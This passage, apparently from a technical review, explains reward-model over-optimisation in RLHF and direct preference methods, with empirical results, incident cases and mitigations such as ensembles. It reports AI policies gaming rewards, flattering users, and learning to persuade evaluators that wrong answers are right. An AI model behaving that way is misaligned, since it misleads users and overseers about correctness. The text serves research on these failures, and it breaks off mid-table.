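These experiments measure how well the proxy stands in for the gold model, which is only a proxy for human judgement. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so choosing the pothole counts as an improvement even though the sponge is the correct answer. More generally, labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a model trained on their choices learns the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe this mismatch between labels and human intentions as the main limitation of their work. Because the experiments don't measure this error, real over-optimisation could begin earlier than it does in their curves.

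The resemblance between the models could have a similar effect. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture and a pretraining lineage, so they may have shared errors that don't show up in the gold reward. Human labellers presumably have less in common with a reward model. On the other hand, the gold model's labels contained no random mistakes and covered responses from the same policy that the researchers then optimised. These conditions favour the proxy, and many developers can't match them.

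The detailed results come from one set of prompts, though the researchers saw visually similar curves in a second environment, WebGPT, which trains models to answer questions using a web browser. They mostly used default PPO settings and note that other settings might produce different trends. The general shape of the curves is better supported than any particular value of α or β, so a developer can't take a safe KL divergence from this paper and apply it to another system.

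### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where β is again the KL coefficient. The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

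L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

This loss depends only on the policy, its starting point and a preference triple, so developers can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without sampling responses or running reinforcement learning. The policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), which is higher for responses that training has made more probable.

To match the score difference of 0.8 between the two wine-stain answers, DPO with β = 0.1 has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 3,000. With β = 0.01, the factor is e⁸⁰. A small β therefore lets the policy move very far from the model it started as, and with only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as these odds increase.

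*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation data. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, (z − 1)², where z is the difference between the implicit rewards. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero and has no gradient once z reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 as a judge to measure how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

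For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse during the rest of the first pass. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, and showed little or none at the largest size. Its loss is lowest when the difference is exactly 1, so it penalises a policy for going past that value.

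The formula that Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula is right.

A policy can exploit a reward it never receives, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to an under-constrained objective. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it doesn't constrain how the policy distributes probability among all the others. Many policies can fit the labels equally well, and some of them write poor responses that nobody compared. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model at least scores the responses that the policy writes.

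Training statistics were little use for predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries. The preferred responses often became less probable during training. Win rates improved as this happened, up to a point, so a falling probability isn't by itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

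Adding a penalty for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also found over-optimisation when a gold reward model scored the summaries. With β = 0.01, all but one of the earlier methods it tested over-optimised, including those with extra regularisation. Its own method, which reweights the training data, avoided the decline and kept the policy much closer to its starting point.

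*RePO* (2025) reports that quality also rises and then falls for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B under another direct method. The researchers varied how many pairs the loss filtered out rather than the KL divergence, so their result shows that too much filtering can do harm but doesn't closely replicate Gao's curves.

### Results from larger and newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the gold-model experiment with more recent models. The gold model was built on Llama 3.3 and the proxies on Qwen3, so they no longer came from the same family. The researchers collected up to 300 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts and used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

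The study found a regular pattern for data, which Gao's team had not. The highest gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This pattern held when label noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser. The law describes the height of the peak, not how steeply gold reward falls after it. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and the researchers leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

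Larger reward models have continued to help in policy training. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even after scores were adjusted for style. It also raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3% compared with the smallest, while programming results differed by less than 1%.

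Raychev and colleagues found a similar effect with their direct and reasoning judges of stories. They used online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and the judge labels them. Doubling the size of the judge was associated with a gain of 116 to 136 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger direct judges kept improving the result up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

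Some of these policies over-optimised. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a reasoning judge that had been fine-tuned on preferences, peaked at 803 points according to the gold judge, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same kind of judge, but without that fine-tuning, scored 542 at the same step. Fine-tuning the judge therefore produced a higher peak but a worse policy at the end of the run.

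Larger policies in this experiment peaked earlier when they trained with a reasoning judge, in contrast to Gao's result. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Gao's team compared peaks by KL divergence and this team compared them by training steps, and a larger policy might move further with each step. With direct judges, larger policies kept achieving higher ratings, so the early decline isn't a general consequence of policy size.

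The same experiment shows that a policy can get a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy opened with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't detect repetition across prompts.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also reproduced over-optimisation with a gold model, and found that it diminished over repeated rounds of the whole procedure. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO-based RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Under DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the KL divergence grew, while the win rate against the starting policy peaked and then fell. Under GRPO, however, the learned reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested.

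*Ultra-DPO* points out that an imperfect reward model can limit how much a policy gains without ever making it worse, and the GRPO run may be such a case. Alternatively, the run may have stopped before true quality peaked. In Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, a slightly better reward model moves the peak much further out, so a run of ordinary length might never reach it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a longer run with the same reward model.

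## Which errors have policies exploited in practice?

When a policy earns high scores for responses that people don't want, the reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from labellers' good choices, or it may have accurately learned choices that favoured the wrong responses.

Let q be the true quality of a response, a the score that would predict the labellers' choices as well as possible, and r the reward model's score. The total error then splits in two:

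r − q = (r − a) + (a − q)

The difference r − a is reward-model error, and a − q is label error. A larger reward model, or more labels from the same people, can reduce reward-model error but does not change label error. Wang and colleagues sort cases by what the policy exploits in their survey of reward hacking, so they class wordiness and flattery together as surface features that raise the score. Sorting by where the error entered separates cases that need different tests, although several real cases involve both kinds of error.

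### Reward models that misread sound labels

#### Length

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. It preferred 62.6% of these edits, while people preferred 76.4%. An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%. It also reports that the model did about as well as people when an edit made the summary longer, preferring 89.2% of those edits compared with 88.6% for people.

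People had some reason to favour longer summaries, because the task limited summaries to 48 tokens and a longer one could usually cover more of the post. In pairs from one supervised model, labellers picked the longer summary 54.4% of the time, and the researchers picked it 55.5% of the time. The trained policy also wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate against human-written references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

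Length explained far more of the gain in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled examples of answers to open questions. Stack has pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by users' votes. RLCD has pairs of chatbot replies, generated with prompts that asked for a better or a worse answer.

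To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. If a policy only moved from short responses to long ones, the average reward within each band would stay the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
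| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Pairs in which the preferred response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, only an estimated 2% of the increase in reward appeared among responses of similar length. This estimate is based on little overlap in length, because few of the trained policy's responses were as short as the starting model's. In a run with three times the KL penalty, responses stayed much shorter, but the share rose only to 15.1%.

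The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a rule based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target such as 156 tokens. Policies trained on this rule beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favour length too. That can't be the whole explanation, because taking the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy wrote (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to be more descriptive to write longer responses. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate on WebGPT fell from 56% to 53%.

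Length bias in these experiments mixes the two kinds of error. The labels favoured longer responses, either because those responses were more informative or because the labels were wrong, and the reward models exaggerated this bias. On WebGPT, the labels favoured the longer response only 55.7% of the time, but the resulting reward scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt.

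The models' behaviour during training helps explain this. They gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer response usually had the higher one, and in the great majority of the models' confident mistakes, the labels favoured the shorter response. On RLCD, the researchers removed pairs until the labels favoured longer responses no more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the labels' overall preference for longer responses wasn't its only cause.

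#### Apologies and pleas for help

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper uses the case to motivate a method for updating the reward model during training, and gives no figures for the collapse. It also doesn't establish whether the preference data favoured apologies, so this can only tentatively be called a reward-model error. One plausible explanation is that labellers rightly preferred apologies when an assistant had made a mistake or couldn't help, and the reward model learned to reward apologies in all circumstances.

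Stiennon and colleagues documented a similar failure in more detail. They optimised one policy to a KL divergence of 250 nats, and it wrote nearly every summary to the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise, the consequences are bad, and the summary ends with a misspelt plea for help. For example, when a man posted about wanting to learn gymnastics, the summary said he was stubbornly postponing the hobby. The researchers note that the summaries still reflected the rough gist of the posts.

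The plea probably arises because many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post includes the question. The researchers also tested their reward models on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of these posts made them worse, but the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the longer version higher 65.7% of the time. The over-optimised policy had trained against an earlier reward model of the same size.

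The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only 25.5% of the time, but it did worse on another test. In 41.6% of cases, it scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice than when it appeared once, compared with 15.4% for the smaller model.

### Labels that reward the wrong thing

#### Copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). With 60,000 human labels, the policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, though they learned to skip greetings and other preambles. Labellers preferred their summaries to human-written references 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. But labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policies' summaries in 55% of comparisons on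 TL;DR and 60% on CNN/Daily Mail.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each type of model on each of two datasets. They found that 26 and 29 of the copying policies' summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised models' summaries.

Labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy doesn't explain this preference. The researchers suspect that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking for copying. Labels arrived continuously while the policy trained, which made quality control difficult, and the researchers didn't catch the problem in time.

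Part of the 84% figure for CNN/Daily Mail may reflect poor references in that dataset. In Stiennon's later study, labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, and the researchers read a sample of these judgements and found them reasonable. The references came from highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Of 20 references that labellers rated far below the opening sentences, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article.

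On Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, Ziegler's labellers preferred a post's first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon's more closely supervised labellers rated such copied extracts poorly. This disagreement makes the TL;DR result the clearer case of label error.

Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter policy also copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from. Better labels probably contributed, and starting from a supervised model may have too. When Ziegler's team started reinforcement learning from a supervised model, copying fell to 6% on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Their labellers still preferred the policies that copied more, by 80% to 20% and 74% to 26% respectively.

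#### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. A labeller who shares the belief may not notice the mistake and prefer the answer that repeats it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used features of the responses in existing human comparisons to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features. The paper also found that people and reward models tended to prefer responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief, but sometimes preferred well-written responses that confirmed it.

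*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring agreement with a user who is right isn't a label error, so counting all agreement as error exaggerates the fault in the labels. A reward model trained on sound labels could still reward flattery if it learned that people like agreement without learning when agreement is justified.

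In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 published checkpoints from five model lineages to see when sycophancy appears. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes supervised fine-tuning, so these findings don't show that preference labels caused the behaviour. The researchers also distinguish two sycophantic behaviours with different origins, and earlier measurements had found some sycophancy in pretrained models.

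#### Persuading evaluators

Policies can also win approval by making wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied policies on question answering and programming, where the researchers could check correctness independently. Training raised evaluators' approval without making the answers more correct, and evaluators misjudged correctness more often. The researchers conclude that the training reward led the policies to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right.

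To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a reward given only for a right answer or a program that passed every unit test. Correctness then increased, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so either measure can improve without a matching gain in the other. The new reward removed the incentive to persuade people of wrong answers. In question answering, however, it also gave the policy no reason to improve its explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked the answer "unsure".

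### Two cases from deployed models

OpenAI has published accounts of two failures in ChatGPT that it traced partly to reward signals. Neither account describes the architecture behind the signals, so it is unclear whether they came from networks with scalar heads.

The data may also differ from the preference triples that reward models usually train on. One of the signals used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, each of which rates a single response without comparing it to another answer to the same prompt. A developer could train a classifier to predict these ratings, but couldn't use them directly in the Bradley-Terry loss.

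#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A change in weighting alone can make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal from user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid reply gets 0.88 and the flattering one 0.62. With 70% of the weight, the candid reply gets 0.58 and the flattering one 0.67. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

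Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

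The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same kind of user approval as the new reward signal, so flattery could raise both the trial results and the reward. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

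#### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a less serious habit. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as an average response without that personality.

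The instructions for the personality included using playful language, which explains part of the difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI took responses generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't, on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how much the scores differed.

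The habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Training applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same parameters produce the text in both settings, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one can make it more likely in the other.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which responses that mention the creatures become supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to mention them. It found many such responses in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, so the company gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to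 mention the creatures.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it built or labelled the personality reward, so we can't easily tell which kind of error this was. The judgements may even have been right for each response taken alone. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or charming, and the problem appeared only when the same joke kept returning. The gold judge in Raychev's story experiment likewise missed a repeated opening line because it judged one story at a time.

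### Why the same labellers can't reveal a label error

Pairwise accuracy on held-out triples tests for reward-model error by measuring how well the reward model predicts the labellers' choices. If labellers favour copied sentences, a reward model that also favours them scores higher than one that doesn't. Asking the same labellers to judge the finished policy doesn't reveal such a bias either, because they apply the same standard they used for the training labels.

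Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Evaluators approve 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 60%. After training, the policy still gets 50 right, but its wrong answers are more convincing. Evaluators now approve 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the approval rate rises to 75%. Even a reward model that predicted these judgements perfectly would have rewarded the change, and a human evaluation would show a clear improvement. Evaluators now approve 60% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, but researchers would discover this only by comparing the policy's answers with the correct ones.

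Ziegler and colleagues warned about this themselves, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. Good results then show only that the policy fits those people's judgements, which may not capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. The researchers published samples so that readers could judge the output, and they measured copying by comparing summaries with the source text.

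Neither Anthropic's comparison of train and test reward models nor Gao's gold-model curves, both described earlier, can reveal errors that are present in both the training labels and the evaluation. New labellers help only if they don't make the same mistakes. Labellers who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer may believe the same false explanation as the original group. Unit tests and known answers avoid this problem for programming and factual questions, but many requests for personal advice have no correct answer to check against.

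## How far can a more robust reward model reduce the problem?

Most attempts to make reward models more robust address what the model learns incorrectly from correct labels, not errors in the labels. Developers change how they train the reward model, or combine scores from several reward models, and then optimise the policy as before.

### Combining several reward models

In an ensemble, developers train several reward models for the same task and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and

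mean − λ · variance

where the variance measures how far the models disagree about one response and λ is a constant that the developers choose.

Suppose five reward models score two answers about the wine stain. One answer gives the sound advice to blot it, and the other confidently recommends an unsuitable product. The table shows what happens if one model overrates the bad advice and if all five do.

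| | Blotting advice | Bad advice, one model wrong | Bad advice, all models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 5.2 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 |
| Mean | 1.30 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Minimum | 1.10 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.29 | −0.41 | 2.39 |

When one of the five models is wrong, the bad advice still has the higher mean score, but blotting scores higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty. The bad advice scores higher under every rule when all five models are wrong by a similar amount.

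Coste and colleagues used a gold-model design like Gao's. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiments both with these labels and with 25% of them flipped. Their main ensemble had five proxies with 44 million parameters each. All five trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training pairs.

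In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores or penalising their variance led to no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01, they stopped it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times when a policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance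 penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that only some of the models scored too highly.

An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough for most of the gain, which persisted when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy. However, the proxies were trained for five passes over the data, while most developers use one. Single models may therefore have memorised more of the flipped labels than they would in practice, which would exaggerate the ensemble's advantage.

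### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

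These reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. A reward model's top-ranked responses also scored lower under models from other pretraining runs than under models from its own run. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times therefore gives an ensemble whose members make many of the same mistakes.

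Ensembles of five reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members were pretrained separately. The researchers used best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, with their largest reward models, and averaged the scores within each ensemble. The chosen summaries beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, single models most often led to falling quality as the training reward rose, and separately pretrained ensembles did so least often.

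The judges were a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a Google language model that compared responses directly. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation, probably because the T5 judge shared some errors with the reward models it was checking.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, whereas Coste's team found it among the best. The minimum also depends on each model's arbitrary zero point. If one model scores everything 10 points lower than the rest, its score is always the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein's team trained with the same kind of centring penalty that Hugging Face offers.

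Even the separately pretrained ensembles had errors that policies exploited. An assistant trained for helpfulness came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. Summaries of news articles, trained for factual consistency, became shorter and dropped numbers. The members of each ensemble had the same tendencies, so combining their scores didn't help.

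A simple model shows why. Write each member's error as B + Eᵢ, where B is common to all k members and the Eᵢ are independent. The error of the mean has variance

Var(B) + Var(E)/k

If Var(B) is 0.2 and Var(E) is 0.3, a single model has an error variance of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.26, but adding more models can't reduce it below 0.2. The variance between members can't be used to detect B, because B shifts all their scores equally and cancels out of the differences between them.

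Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the policy. As the number k of independently trained reward models grows, the best policy for their mean score approaches the quality of the best policy for the score such models would give on average. The gap in quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the reward models are right on average, the policy therefore approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward, but any bias they share carries over to the policy.

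Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many models they need. Its worst-case constant grows exponentially as the KL coefficient β falls. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it can reach about 5 billion.

The source of the labels may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In Coste's design, any quirk of the gold model counts as quality. Human preference data contain patterns, such as a slight advantage for longer summaries, that every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate.

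Multiple reward models can also help with DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response increase. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) instead give the policy a finite target by training the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses to match the difference between a reward model's scores. A more cautious version uses a family of reward models and maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across them. It performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. As with the minimum score, this requires at least one of the reward models to be reasonably accurate.

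### Cheaper relatives of the ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models needs five networks in memory and five scores for every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, then average each parameter across the models instead of averaging their scores. This produces one network, which takes no more memory or compute to run than any of the originals.

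Averaging the reward models' parameters works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be linearly mode connected, meaning performance stays good along the straight line between their parameters. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. On a summarisation task, Ramé and colleagues report that a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

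Merging requires models with a shared starting point, which rules out the separately pretrained members that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments. A merged network also gives only one score, so developers can't penalise disagreement between members.

With a linear head on a frozen backbone, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the mean of the products wᵢ · h equals the product of the mean weights and h. An ensemble of such heads would achieve little if they differed only in their random seed, because the loss with a squared penalty has a single minimum and all the heads would converge to the same weights. To produce different scores, they would need different training pairs or different backbones.

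*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several linear heads on one shared backbone, fine-tunes them together and takes the lowest score. This saves memory, but any error in the shared features affects every head.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared weight averaging with other remedies by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate against the supervised model fell while its reward kept rising. Weight averaging reduced the fall. The best final win rate came from keeping the reward model unchanged and transforming its scores. This method subtracts a reference response's score from each response's score, then applies a logistic function to flatten extreme values.

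### Keeping the language head

Yang and colleagues designed their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) to protect the backbone's features while it learns preferences. The network keeps its word-predicting head beside the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimises

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the usual pairwise loss and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss is

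L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x))

which falls as the language head gives the preferred response y_w a higher probability. If preference training distorts the hidden states so much that they no longer support writing, this term rises and pushes back. Scoring a response needs only the reward head.

The researchers derived the loss by imagining a reward model trained against an adversarial policy, meant to produce responses that the model overrates. The best such policy has the exponential form given earlier, and substituting it leads to text-generation terms. They then gave the two heads separate parameters, which loosens the link between the reward and that policy, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee robustness.

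The method improved accuracy most on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training pairs and Gemma-2B-it as the backbone, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, but only from 72.1% to 73.2% on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data. An ensemble of three ordinary reward models reached 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 72.8% on Unified-Feedback.

To test over-optimisation, the researchers trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used them for best-of-n selection from up to 405 responses, a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the starting policy. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, gold reward rose about 1.5 above the starting policy's level for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Under PPO, gold reward began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. When the researchers flipped 25%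 of the labels, policies trained or selected with GRM still reached a gold reward above 1.0 without a significant decline.

A gold model scored these responses, rather than people. It was a Mistral 7B model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and the 7-billion-parameter proxies started from the same model family. GRM preserves the backbone's original features, so its scores could match the gold model's partly because both models started from similar features. GRM also did better with proxies built on Gemma, where this explanation doesn't apply, but its advantage was smaller.

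### Uncertainty from one reward model

Another way to avoid the extra computation of an ensemble is to estimate uncertainty within a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to replace the variance between ensemble members with an estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model.

A standard approach treats the trained backbone as fixed and works out how precisely the labels determine the weights of the linear head. Let δ again be the difference between two responses' hidden states. The variance of the predicted score difference is about

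δᵀA⁻¹δ, where A = Σᵢ σ(w·δᵢ)(1 − σ(w·δᵢ)) δᵢδᵢᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, and λI is a small constant times the identity matrix. If a single feature differs by 1 in each of 400 pairs, and the model gives each label a probability of about a half, each pair contributes 0.25 to the sum. A is then about 100, and the standard deviation of the feature's weight is about 0.1. If the feature differs in only four pairs, the standard deviation is about 1. Developers can therefore use the estimate to spot responses with features that the labelled pairs rarely covered.

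The variance can't be used to detect a bias that the labels support. If thousands of pairs favour longer answers, the data determine the weight on length precisely, so the variance is small.

#### A reward built from a few non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the form of the reward as well. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes

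r(x, y) = θ · Φ

where θ describes one response and Φ gives each factor a weight that is the same for all responses. No entry of either can be negative, so a factor can add to a score but never subtract from it. The backbone outputs a probability distribution for each entry of θ instead of a fixed value, and Φ also has a distribution. Training maximises the likelihood of the labels minus a penalty for departing from prior distributions that favour values near zero. Each response should then activate few factors, and factors that don't help consistently across the data should get almost no weight.

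The researchers compared several methods on the same 40,000 pairs with Gemma-2B-it as the backbone. InfoRM (2024) limits how much information the reward can draw from the hidden state, to exclude irrelevant features.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
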